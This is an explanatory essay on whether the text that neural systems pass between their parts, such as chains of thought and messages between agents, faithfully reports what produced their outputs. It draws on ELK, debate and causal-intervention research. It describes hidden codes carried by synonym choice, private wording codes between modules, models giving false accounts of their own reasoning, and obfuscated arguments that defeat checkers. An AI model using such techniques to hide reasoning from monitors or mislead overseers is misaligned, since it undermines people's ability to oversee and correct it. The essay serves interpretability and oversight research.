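# Are natural-language intermediate representations in neural systems faithful?

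## Neural systems that pass text between their parts

A natural-language intermediate representation, or intermediate text, is ordinary text that a neural network, or a system of several networks, produces on the way from its input to its final output. For example, a language model may work through a sum in sentences before giving the total, or one program may summarise a report for a second program that then makes a decision. People usually read intermediate text to learn why the system did what it did, and researchers call the text faithful when it correctly reports what produced the result. Readers can rarely tell whether the text is faithful from reading it alone, because a system can produce a sensible account of a decision that came about in some other way.

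### What happens inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It runs in stages, called layers, and each layer takes lists of numbers from the layer below and passes new lists to the layer above. A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer then produces one list, called an activation, for every position in the input. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and each of its activations holds 12,288 numbers. Nobody assigned meanings to these numbers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in the brain, which also carries information that an observer cannot easily decode.

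The network's top layer converts the activation at the last position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again. Generating a page of text takes hundreds of these runs.

Training sets the network's weights. In gradient descent, a program measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program repeats this a very large number of times. A language model is first trained to predict the next token of existing text.

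In reinforcement learning, a model makes many complete attempts at a task, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. Developers need to recognise a good result, but they don't need to know how to reach one. They often use reinforcement learning when text sits in the middle of a system, because gradient descent relies on calculating how a slightly different output would have changed the error, and a program can't change its choice of word from "safe" to "stolen" by a small amount.

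### Where intermediate text occurs

The most familiar case is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. Asked how many eggs remain after a cook uses seven from three boxes of twelve, a model may write "3 × 12 = 36, and 36 − 7 = 29" before answering 29. Safety researchers read chains of thought for signs of planned misbehavior.

The structure of these networks gives a reason to expect useful information in the chain of thought. Within a single run, numbers move only upward through the layers, and the top layer's results can return to the bottom layer only as a token. A calculation that needs more successive steps than the network has layers must therefore put some of its progress into tokens. The speaker in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, concludes that sufficiently complicated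 computations cannot stay hidden in the activations. The speaker also reports that, in practice, models told to keep some information out of their chain of thought often fail to do so.

This argument applies only to long calculations. A large model could easily have computed the egg sum, 29, within its layers, without writing the sentences. A good deal of information can also pass from earlier positions to later ones without appearing as words, because each layer can use the activations that the layer below computed for earlier tokens.

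Text also passes between separate models. In a system for reading medical trials, for example, one model might search a paper and write "The control group received a sugar pill", and a second model, which never sees the paper, might then answer whether the trial used a placebo. Agents, which are language models with tools and some freedom to act on their own, send one another longer messages, such as assignments and progress reports. If the second model receives only the message, the message is a natural-language bottleneck, a point where all information must pass through text to go further. Anything the second model gets right about the paper, other than by a lucky guess, must come from the message. But the second model may not interpret the message as a human would, because two models with a shared training history could have come to use the same words differently.

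The remaining case is text that describes an activation, written by a second model that receives numbers from inside the model under study. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* collected activations from a target model working under an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, and trained another model to answer plain questions about the target's tendencies from those activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which pair a model that turns an activation into text with a model that turns the text back into the activation.

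A description of this kind is separate from the computation it describes, so an error in the description does not change the target model's output. An error in the message about the sugar pill, however, would probably lead to a wrong answer about the placebo, which somebody might notice.

### A network with text between its layers

In early 2022 Jared Kaplan, a physicist and co-founder of Anthropic, suggested putting text inside the network. He was commenting on the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an announcement that offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The problem is to find a way to train a model so that it honestly answers straightforward questions whenever it knows the answer.

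Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy retells the standard illustration in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022). An AI operates the defences of a vault that holds a diamond, and its trainers want it to tell them whether the diamond is still there. A robber may tamper with the cameras, and the trainers can reward only answers that look true to them. While people can follow events, an AI that reports what happened earns the same reward as one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe. Their answers differ once the camera shows a false picture. Both would answer in clear English throughout, so clear English is weak evidence that an AI is reporting what happened.

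Kaplan had asked the Alignment Research Center for a strategy that solves the problem and whose only failing is that it sacrifices too much capability. He argued that improving an inefficient solution is often easier than finding an efficient one from scratch. He would accept a very large loss of capability, even one that grows as systems become more capable, as long as it put no ceiling on how capable they could eventually be. Passing text between layers fits that request, and he filed it under the slogan "enforce interpretability at any cost".

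The design replaces some of a network's activations with natural language, so certain layers can pass information to the next layer only in words. In the vault example (an illustration, not Kaplan's), the lower layers might process the camera image and the state of the locks and output "A man is placing a screen in front of the camera". The layers above would receive only that sentence, not the activations behind it. Unlike a chain of thought, the sentence would be a bottleneck, because no information could bypass it through the activations.

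Kaplan did not expect the words alone to be enough, and most of his comment concerns restrictions on them. He would require the language to be fully understandable, and changes to a subsystem's input to cause sensible changes in its output. If someone replaces the sentence about the screen with "The room is empty", the layers above should stop responding as if there were a robbery. If their output stays the same, the sentence was not guiding them. If their output changes in a bizarre way, they were using the sentence for something other than its meaning. This kind of check is an intervention, in which a researcher changes the text or an activation and observes the effect on the result.

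People would then verify that the language is relevant, meaningful and concise. Conciseness matters because a long, rambling message could contain information that no reader would notice. People could never read all of such a network's text, so Kaplan would train other AI systems to make the same judgements at larger scale. Kaplan would also add some adversarial training, in which developers search for cases that break a system and train it on those cases.

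Kaplan's last safeguard is to have AI systems below human level paraphrase each message before the next layer receives it, to make it hard for the whole system to pass hidden coded messages. He doesn't say why the paraphrasers should be weak, but presumably a weak model is less likely to recognise a hidden code and carry it over into the new wording. Such a code could lie in the choice of synonyms. If a message has ten places where either of two synonyms would do, the choices can encode 2^10, or 1,024, different signals without changing what the message means to a human reader.

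The same difficulty came up when the Alignment Research Center judged the contest entries. Many entrants proposed rewarding a model for answers that help a second model, most often by helping it guess the activations of the network under study. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* points out that a model could send large amounts of information through phrasing and syntax without changing the meaning. Paraphrasing the answers would remove that information. But a subtler signal could lie in the choice of what to assert about matters that the human reader cannot check, and a paraphraser that preserves content would preserve that signal too.

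All this would make the network less capable. Kaplan thought a large loss almost certain and an enormous one possible. The loss could be large because text can carry much less information than activations. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so one token can carry at most about 16 bits, and a sentence of twenty tokens a little over 300. A single GPT-3 activation vector, at 16 bits per number, can hold nearly 200,000 bits. No network uses all of that capacity, so the comparison exaggerates the loss, but the gap is wide. Kaplan also found it plausible that the loss would be much smaller for extremely capable systems than for the models of 2022. He offers no argument for this, but it has some appeal, because people lose a great deal when they put a thought into words, and organisations of people who communicate in words still get difficult things done.

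In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, an AI safety engineer, proposed a research direction called "externalized reasoning oversight", which means supervising the reasoning that a model puts into words. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* raises the concern that developers may instead build models that reason in their activations, which the field calls "neuralese", and looks for architectures that would move more of the reasoning into text.

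### How much happens between one text and the next

A crucial question, according to Kaplan, is how powerful the subsystems that communicate in text may be. At the cautious end, each subsystem is at human level or well below it. A person could then, in principle, do any subsystem's work by hand, reading the incoming message, writing the outgoing one, and comparing it with what the subsystem produced. At the risky end, a single text layer splits the system into two halves, each a powerful network, and that text is the only part of the computation not represented as numbers.

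A 96-layer network could produce text after every four layers or only once, after layer 48. In the first case, a reader could inspect 23 messages between input and output, and no stretch of hidden calculation would be longer than four layers. In the second, the reader would have one message and two hidden stretches of 48 layers each. It would be correct to describe both networks as passing their information through natural language.

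The number of layers is only a rough guide to power, since a subsystem can itself be a complete language model. A team of large-model agents may exchange thousands of readable messages and still belong near the risky end of Kaplan's range, because each agent does so much internal computation between reading one message and writing the next.

Kaplan himself noted that a system built from small parts might still grow so large and intricate that it shows "emergent bad and inscrutable behavior", even though a reader can follow each step and finds it reasonable. Suppose two pricing agents work for two shops that sell the same book. The first writes: "Set our price one per cent below the other shop's, so that buyers choose us." The second shop has no copy in stock and would have to buy one from the first, so its agent writes: "Set our price 25 per cent above the other shop's, to cover the purchase."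 Both messages are clear and give a decent reason, but each round of adjustments multiplies the price by 0.99 times 1.25, or about 1.24. After twenty rounds, a book that began at £20 costs more than £1,400.

Anyone can find the cause in a system made of two rules and a pocket calculator, but in a system with thousands of parts and a different message at every step, the cause might be in the text and every reader could still miss it, even reading line by line.

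Kaplan also put the worry another way, saying that the answers to simple, big-picture questions may not be located in any one place. In the toy case, what matters most to either shop's owner is that the price is getting out of control, but no message contains that fact because each is about a single adjustment. Kaplan thought that further models, trained to extract the larger picture from the text, would help. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center replied that the danger depends first on what training had rewarded.

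Someone evaluating such a system may therefore have a complete transcript in which every line is readable and every step is reasonable. What else must be true for the transcript to explain what the system did?

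## Decide what is being claimed about the text

Calling such a transcript faithful could mean any of six things: that the text is readable, that it is true, that the system used it, that the system used it for its meaning, that it is complete, or that it is enough to explain the whole. A good deal of research seems to miss these differences. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought, which appeared between April 2024 and June 2025, by what each assumed about the reasoning text. In 217 of them, a method or a safety argument depended on the text being an account of the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. The count is rough because a language model made it from excerpts, but even half that number would be a lot of papers relying on that assumption.

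### Six claims

Text is readable if its intended reader can follow it. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm, and it writes that the third side is 16 cm. That sentence is readable but false, because the third side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm.

Text is true if its statements are correct, which depends on what they are about. Most intermediate text is about the task, but some is about the computation itself. Barez and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, added 36 and 59 partly by looking up roughly what numbers of that size add up to. When asked for its method, it described the one children learn at school, which involves carrying a digit. That method gives the right answer, but the model's report of having used it was false.

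Text may be true and still have played no part in producing the result. In one task from *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026), a model marks a student's chemistry answer by filling in a checklist of true-or-false items, each worth some points, and then gives a total. The checklist may be right on every line and add up exactly to the total even if the model guessed the total directly from the student's answer. To test whether the total depended on the checklist, Somov and colleagues edited the checklists, and the totals often did not change to match.

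A system may also depend on text, in the sense that changing the text changes the result, without using the text's ordinary meaning. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, imagine a program that computes the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...), working out each one from those already on its list. A variant adds 10 to each number before writing it down and subtracts 10 whenever it reads one. Its list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program works just as well. The program depends on the numbers in this list, but a reader who took them at face value would misread it, because the 24, for example, stands for 14.

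Text is complete if it includes everything that affected the result. Suppose a model that handles loan applications writes "The applicant earns £40,000, so approve." If someone changes the figure to £10,000, the model refuses the loan, but rewording the sentence without changing its meaning has no effect, so the model is using the sentence's meaning. The text is still incomplete if the model also refuses everyone from certain postcodes and never mentions postcodes.

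"Everything that mattered" can't include every step. Levy and colleagues compare a language model to a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard, one word at a time, and who forgets everything not on the board every ten seconds. That person might do several sums in their head and write down only the last. Barez and colleagues therefore ask only for the causes that were critical to the result. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets the practical standard of enough detail for an outside observer to reproduce the model's prediction. The same paper argues that a chain of thought that omits a cue in the prompt may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, whereas Barez and colleagues count completeness as part of faithfulness. The two papers could agree about what a model did and still disagree about whether its text was faithful, so it is better to state the specific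 claim than to use the word. In the loan case the omission matters, because an observer who relied on the text would predict most decisions correctly but get the excluded postcodes wrong.

Text can be complete without being readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility and coverage separately, so a chain of thought in a language the user did not write in may get zero for legibility and full marks for coverage. Neither score measures whether the answer agrees with the reasoning.

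Even complete text may not be enough to explain how the whole system behaves. The two pricing agents' messages omitted nothing, but to understand why the book became so expensive, a reader still has to combine the agents' rules and notice that every round raises the price.

### Plausible and faithful accounts

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. People usually judge an explanation by whether it makes sense, which doesn't distinguish the two. For example, a developer could train a separate program on human-written explanations so that it writes similar ones for a model's decisions. This training would make the program's explanations plausible, but nothing in it would make them reflect how the model decided.

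Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it and it affects a legal decision.

An explanation can help people without being faithful, so testing whether it helps does not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most to a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and distrust the others, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model relied on.

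Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use people's opinion of the explanation or the correct answer to the task. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful, they would already understand the model and not need the explanation. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer should also include whatever went wrong.

Barez and colleagues partly depart from this. They require the steps to causally affect the answer, the answer to depend on the steps, and the reasoning to be complete and sound, where "sound" means that it follows proper standards such as those of logic. But they concede that soundness isn't a strict requirement, because a model can itself reason badly. That seems right, because if a model took the triangle's third side to be 16 cm and based its answer on that, a faithful record has to include the 16.

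In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked 80 people which of four earlier sentences in a chain of thought the model had needed to write a particular later sentence. The participants chose correctly 29% of the time, and guessing would have given 25%. The test was harsh. In one question the correct choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", which may influence the model's next phrase without influencing its answer. The participants could not trace how one sentence led to another, but they might still have been right about why the model answered as it did.

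Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no matter. Every explanation simplifies, so on some input it will differ from what the model did. They preferred to ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks and inputs. Most of the six claims can also hold to different degrees and for different tasks and inputs. For example, a model may use its chain of thought on hard sums and ignore it on easy ones.

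### The effect that passes through the text

Call the input X, the text T and the output Y. The input can affect the output through the text (X → T → Y), but it may also affect the output directly (X → Y). The direct path is absent in a natural-language bottleneck but nearly always present with a chain of thought, because the model can still read the question while it writes the answer.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, use this picture to define three properties of a faithful chain of thought:

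- It is sufficient if knowing T leaves little uncertainty about Y. In the notation of information theory, H(Y | T) is low.
- It is complete if, for someone who already knows T, learning X adds almost nothing about Y, or I(X; Y | T) ≈ 0.
- It is necessary if changing T changes Y, which is what the claim "used" means here.

None of these guarantees the others. A chain of thought may be sufficient, in that it leads clearly to the answer, even though the model would have given the same answer whatever it had written. Jia and colleagues stress that transcripts alone can't establish necessity. Testing for it requires changing the text and observing the result.

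To measure how much of the input's influence passes through the text, one needs a definition that leaves the bypass out. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, supplies it. He holds the input fixed and gives the intermediate variable the value that it would have had under a different input. In a dispute about hiring, X might be an applicant's sex, T the applicant's qualifications and Y the employer's decision. The effect of sex through qualifications is then the change in a man's chances if he stays a man but has the qualifications that he would have had as a woman. For a system that produces text, the definition becomes:

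effect through the text = Y(x, T(x′)) − Y(x, T(x))

Here x is the actual input, x′ is another input, T(x′) is the text that x′ would have produced, and Y(x, t) is the output for input x with text t. If the output isn't a number, Y can stand for the probability of a particular answer. The direct effect is the change in output when the input changes but the text stays the same: Y(x′, T(x)) − Y(x, T(x)).

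Nobody can carry out this procedure on a job applicant. Pearl notes that researchers can rarely test the same individual under both conditions, and he spends much of his paper working out which assumptions allow an estimate without such a test. A language model is easier to study because a researcher can run it again from the same starting point with a different text.

*Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to chains of thought. One of its questions was whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the reasoning was that Poseidon is a Greek god of the sea while Vulcan is a Roman god of fire and metalworking. This was paired with the question of whether Poseidon is similar to Neptune, where the reasoning was that both are gods of the sea. The experiment gives a model the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning. If the answer changes from no to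 yes, the text caused the change, because the question stayed the same. GPT-4, a model from 2023, changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received altered reasoning, but a model might also have a good reason to ignore text about a god who isn't in the question.

The effect through the text and the direct effect need not add up to the total. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when under treatment, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin, so the direct effect is zero. If aspirin does nothing without the treatment, the effect through aspirin is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. A model might answer "yes" only when both the question and its own text point to "yes". In a case where both point to "no", a researcher could swap in text that points to "yes", see no change, and wrongly conclude that the text has no influence. The researcher would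 detect the influence by starting from a case where both point to "yes" and swapping in text that points to "no".

### Interchange interventions

A swap that changes the output shows that the text or activation matters, but not that it plays the role someone supposes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) tests the supposed role with interchange interventions. Researchers replace part of a network's computation on one input with the corresponding part from its computation on another, then compare the output with a prediction made in advance.

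Their worked example is a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two, holds that sum in a particular activation, and then adds the third. To test this, a researcher runs the network on 4, 5 and 6 and saves the activation, then runs it on 1, 2 and 3 with the saved activation in place of the new one. If the hypothesis is right, the output will be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. An output of 9 would suggest that the activation held only the first number, since 4 + 2 + 3 = 9, and an output of 6 would suggest that the network doesn't use the activation at all.

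For single-digit numbers there are 1,000 possible inputs, and so a million ordered pairs to try. If every swap gives the predicted result, and every swap of the part that holds the third number does too, the hypothesis is a causal abstraction of the network, which is a simpler account whose parts affect the result just as the matching parts of the network do.

Geiger and colleagues contrast this with probing, in which a researcher trains a small separate model to predict some quantity from an activation. A probe can succeed even when the network does not use that quantity, as in a small network they construct.

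Real networks rarely match a simple account on every swap, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that give the predicted output. According to a post from the Stanford AI Lab, a network can answer every ordinary test question correctly and still score less than 100% on this measure. The post also treats the analysis of effects through an intermediate variable as a special case of the method, where the simple account has only an input, an intermediate variable and an output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later made the method part of a general theory, which uses the same accuracy to measure how closely an account fits.

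With text, researchers don't have to search for where the network holds a quantity, as they do with activations. But they still have to state in advance what the text means and what the system should output if it uses that meaning.

### An invented example: late deliveries

Suppose a shop receives 100 complaints about late delivery, half from old customers and half from new ones. A summary module reads each complaint and writes either "arrived late" or "was delayed". A refund module receives only the summary, and it pays only when the summary is "arrived late".

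| Customers | "Arrived late" | "Was delayed" | Refund rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 old | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 50 new | 5 | 45 | 10% |

An auditor who read the summaries would find nothing wrong, since every one is clear and true. The summaries would also meet the three conditions that Jia and colleagues define: the summary determines the decision, the original complaint adds nothing further, and changing the summary can change the decision. The effect through the summary accounts for the whole gap in refund rates between old and new customers. Replacing an old customer's summary with that of a randomly chosen new customer lowers the average chance of a refund from 90% to 10%, and there is no direct effect.

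The two phrases mean the same thing, so the ordinary meaning of the summaries can't explain why one customer gets a refund and another doesn't, even though the auditor might report from those figures that the text fully explains the refunds. No summary mentions how long anyone has been a customer, so the text is incomplete for a reader even though the refund module received nothing else. Jia and colleagues partly guard against this by measuring sufficiency with a separate model instead of the one that wrote the text. A reader who didn't know the refund module's rule couldn't tell which phrase leads to a refund.

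An interchange intervention exposes the problem. If the refund module's decisions depended on what the summaries mean, exchanging the summaries of an old and a new customer would leave both decisions unchanged. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 such pairs. In 45 × 45 + 5 × 5 = 2,050 of them the two summaries differ, and exchanging them reverses both decisions. The hypothesis that the decisions depend on meaning therefore predicts the outcome correctly in only 450 pairs (18%), while the hypothesis that they depend on the words "arrived late" does so in all 2,500.

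The auditor could also give all 100 customers the same wording. Everyone gets a refund if it is "arrived late" and no one does if it is "was delayed", so the 80-point gap between old and new customers disappears either way. The text is true and used, but not for its meaning. The choice of phrase has become a private code, which is wording that passes information between trained parts that it doesn't express in ordinary language. This could happen without anyone intending it, because the summary module may have picked up a difference in how old and new customers write. A similar doubt applies to natural language autoencoders, whose text might identify an activation without describing it.

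### Evidence for each claim

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that people often mistake for support |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | The intended readers can restate the text correctly | The text is fluent |
| True | Someone has checked its statements against what they are about: the input, the world or the computation | The text is plausible, or the final answer is right |
| Used | The output changes when a researcher swaps in the text from another input and keeps the original input | The text agrees with the output |
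| Used for its meaning | Changes in meaning alter the output as that meaning predicts, and changes in wording alone do not | The output changes when the text changes |
| Complete | Readers who take the text in its ordinary sense can predict the output, even when a suspected hidden cause varies | The text is long and detailed, or the output module receives nothing else |
| Enough to explain the whole | Readers can use the text to predict how the whole system will behave in new situations | Every step is clear and reasonable |

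## Check whether sensible steps would explain the result at all

A careful reader may be unable to explain a result even when every step of the transcript seems true and the system used each step for its ordinary meaning. Without any lie or private code, small errors may add up, a selection of true statements may mislead, the answer to a question about the whole may not be in any single step, or a long argument may contain a flaw that nobody can find.

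### Small errors and one-sided selections

Even good readers sometimes approve a step that is wrong. If each of 100 approved steps has a 99% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 0.99^100, or about 37%. Raising that to 95% would require each step to have a 99.95% chance of being right, and few people can judge a sentence that reliably.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes how this happened in practice. It reports tests of debate, a method in which two debaters defend different answers to a question and a judge who knows less than they do picks the winner. The method is meant for AI debaters, but in these experiments people took every role, and the questions were physics problems. One honest argument had reached about 30 statements when less than half of it was written out. To side with the honest debater on a single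 statement, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

The 37% figure also assumes that every step must be right for the result to be right. If a system calculates an answer by three independent methods, each right 90% of the time, and takes the majority answer, the result is right about 97% of the time. And if all the errors come from misreading the question at the start, a run is either all right or all wrong, so the chance of error doesn't grow with each step. The number of steps in a transcript therefore matters less than the number that could each ruin the result on their own.

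Selection can mislead a reader even when every statement is true. Suppose a model summarises 20 true findings about a medicine, 10 favourable and 10 unfavourable, by quoting three of them. Of the 1,140 possible sets of three, 120 are entirely favourable and 120 entirely unfavourable, so even a random choice gives a one-sided summary 21% of the time. A biased model could produce one every time, and a reader who checked each quotation against its source would find no errors.

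Detecting such a leaning takes a series of summaries. If a model summarised five medicines with equally balanced evidence and chose its quotations at random, all five summaries would be purely favourable about once in 77,000 attempts.

Debaters in the physics experiments used the same trick. They could make several correct claims that together gave a false impression, and the rules forced the honest debater to contest one claim at a time. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything the debaters had said in that round. The honest debater could then argue about the overall impression. This helps only if the honest debater knows enough to explain why the impression is false. Someone reading a transcript alone would need to see all 20 findings.

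### An answer that lies in no single step

Suppose a system helps someone choose between three flats, A, B and C. It compares two at a time, gives a reason and keeps the winner. It prefers A to B because A is cheaper, B to C because B is nearer the station, and C to A because C is bigger. Each reason is true, and a sensible person might give any of them.

If the system compares A and B first, A wins but then loses to C, so the system recommends C. If it starts with B and C, it recommends A, and if it starts with A and C, it recommends B. The same three preferences could therefore have led it to recommend any of the flats, and it chose C because it happened to compare A and B first. Someone reading the transcript to find out why would probably conclude that it chose C because C is bigger.

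No sentence in the transcript states this, and the reader can't work it out from a single run, because the system never compares B with C in that run. Running the system again with the flats in a different order would reveal it immediately. Kaplan's worry about big-picture questions applies even to a system this small.

### A flaw that nobody can find

Supporters of debate hoped it would let people check arguments too long to read. One debater breaks a claim into smaller claims, the opponent picks the one that looks wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a claim small enough for the judge to settle. The judge reads only one branch of the argument. But this works only if the opponent knows which claim is wrong.

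Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often keep anyone from knowing which step of an argument is false, and they called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In their clearest example, a debater who has to defend a false claim, F, picks another statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false. The debater then asserts that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is false, the first assertion is false and the second is true, because in formal logic "if A, then F" holds whenever A is false. If A is true, the second assertion is false because F is false.

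An opponent who can't tell whether A is true doesn't know which assertion to attack. The debater can split both assertions again in the same way, using new statements, to get four assertions, exactly one of which is false. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 assertions. The opponent may be certain that F is false and still have to admit that each one is 99.9% likely to be true.

A similar case involves RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A quick test proves that it has factors without finding any. A dishonest debater can claim it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't say which without a search nobody can carry out. Barnes and Christiano doubted this example would cause trouble in a real debate, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding a mistake in the proof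 of the quick test is far easier than finding the factors.

They were more worried about the physics problems, which were about things like icebergs and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every problem they were studying. They saw no easy way to tell these arguments from honest ones, which were also long and depended on many statements all being right.

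This was a demonstration by a small group of skilled debaters, so it doesn't measure how often the tactic succeeds. When a reader asked whether the group had shown the arguments to other experts, one debater replied that they had not done so systematically. The debater added that AI models might be better at the tactic than people.

An expert's real reason for believing something may be structured differently from any argument a layperson could follow. Barnes and Christiano observed that even honest debaters sometimes had to give an argument that didn't match how they had reached their conclusion, because they had used shortcuts learnt from experience. A model that has to write for laypeople could be in the same position. It might produce a long, readable argument, and if the argument had a flaw, the model might not be able to find it either.

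Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a long argument only when checking steps at random would expose a flaw. Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps and a reader checks 100 of them. If one false step can ruin the conclusion, the reader has a 1% chance of finding it. If it takes 500 false steps to ruin the conclusion, the reader has a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

One commenter suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance and quote from each other's. One of the researchers agreed that this would work, but only for arguments short enough to write out. Another commenter suggested debating whether an argument was obfuscated. The researchers thought this was the obvious next step, but an expert's suspicion may come from having solved many physics problems, and that experience is hard to present to a judge as a series of steps.

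*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes the opponent's need to find the false subclaim. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and states whether its probability is too high or too low. If the prover is right about the direction, the reward depends on how far off the estimate was. The prover splits that subclaim in the next round, and a human judges the last one.

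Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, and if the prover does the same in the next round, it will be off by at most one percentage point. A prover who can't identify which estimates are wrong therefore earns almost nothing.

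Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, avoid being beaten by any dishonest prover without using much more computation than the prover. An honest prover is guaranteed a good result only if the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims produce only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of being wrong, so a low ρ means a stable argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, ρ is 4 for the claim that most of them do.

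If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. Suppose exactly one subclaim, chosen at random, fails. Each subclaim then has a 10% chance of failing, but the conclusion is certain to fail. The method takes less work than checking the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, so it saves no work here. If a prover can find only unstable ways to split a true claim, the method rejects the argument because it can't distinguish that argument from a false one of the same kind.

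So far this is a mathematical result, and the July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. It is also limited to small splits, because the bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The estimator can also win without locating the flaw. The judge then learns not to trust the argument, which is useful in training, but a reader would not learn where the argument went wrong.

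### Aims that no member has

Christiano has also studied an idealised system that consists only of people and their messages. A man called Hugh answers questions with the help of a machine, which answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. In effect, Hugh consults copies of himself, who consult further copies, so each person in a large tree handles one small question. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is hard to imagine a more readable system, since a well-meaning person writes every message.

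In 2019 he nevertheless raised the possibility that such a tree could, as a whole, pursue an aim that none of its members has. Suppose each person asks three others whether a project is dangerous and, out of caution, reports danger if any of them does. The people at the bottom of the tree wrongly see danger in 5% of harmless projects. The false alarm rate rises to 14% one level up, then to 37%, 75% and 98% over the next three levels. The tree opposes nearly every project, although everyone in it would gladly approve a harmless one.

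It might be fairer to call this a bias than an aim, because a system with an aim finds another way when someone blocks the first. But the tree also finds other ways to some extent. If someone forbids reports about cost, reports about safety will still reach the top, because the rule passes up whatever alarms remain.

Messages that spread well could produce behaviour that looks more like pursuing an aim. Advice that persuades people to pass it on will spread whether or not it is sound. If a few people get the wording slightly wrong, others who know the usual version may correct it, which helps the advice persist. Each person sees only advice that looks reasonable. Nobody selected the advice for its effects on the whole tree, so this behaviour is emergent, unlike behaviour that training has rewarded.

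HCH is a thought experiment, so this shows only that readable messages and good intentions do not rule out such an aim. It doesn't settle whether the tree could discover the aim for itself. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano asks whether large enough teams of people can carry out any reasoning that works, or some of it is beyond human understanding. He calls a system "ascription universal" if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. A tree with this property could presumably recognise an aim that had arisen in a smaller tree. Christiano believes that the safety of iterated amplification, a training method that is meant to approximate such trees, depends largely on whether HCH has the property.

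### Labels on the parts

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued that neural networks are no less interpretable than systems built from logic or probability. Nothing guarantees that the label on each box in a diagram of a logical system matches the box's contents, although these labels tend to make people think the system is more interpretable. A logical system large enough to do what a neural network does would also have an enormous number of boxes.

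A researcher who works on programs that write programs objected that there were real counterexamples, such as decision trees built to imitate neural networks. A decision tree is a series of questions with a branch for each answer, and anyone can trace a decision back through it. Another commenter replied that if a tree were big enough to imitate GPT-3, people still couldn't predict what it would do in a new situation without running it. The commenter added that they would understand even less if the tree solved problems step by step, using its own output as its next input. The researcher thought that being able to trace a decision was already an improvement over neural networks, and pointed out that the same complaint applies to any large piece of software.

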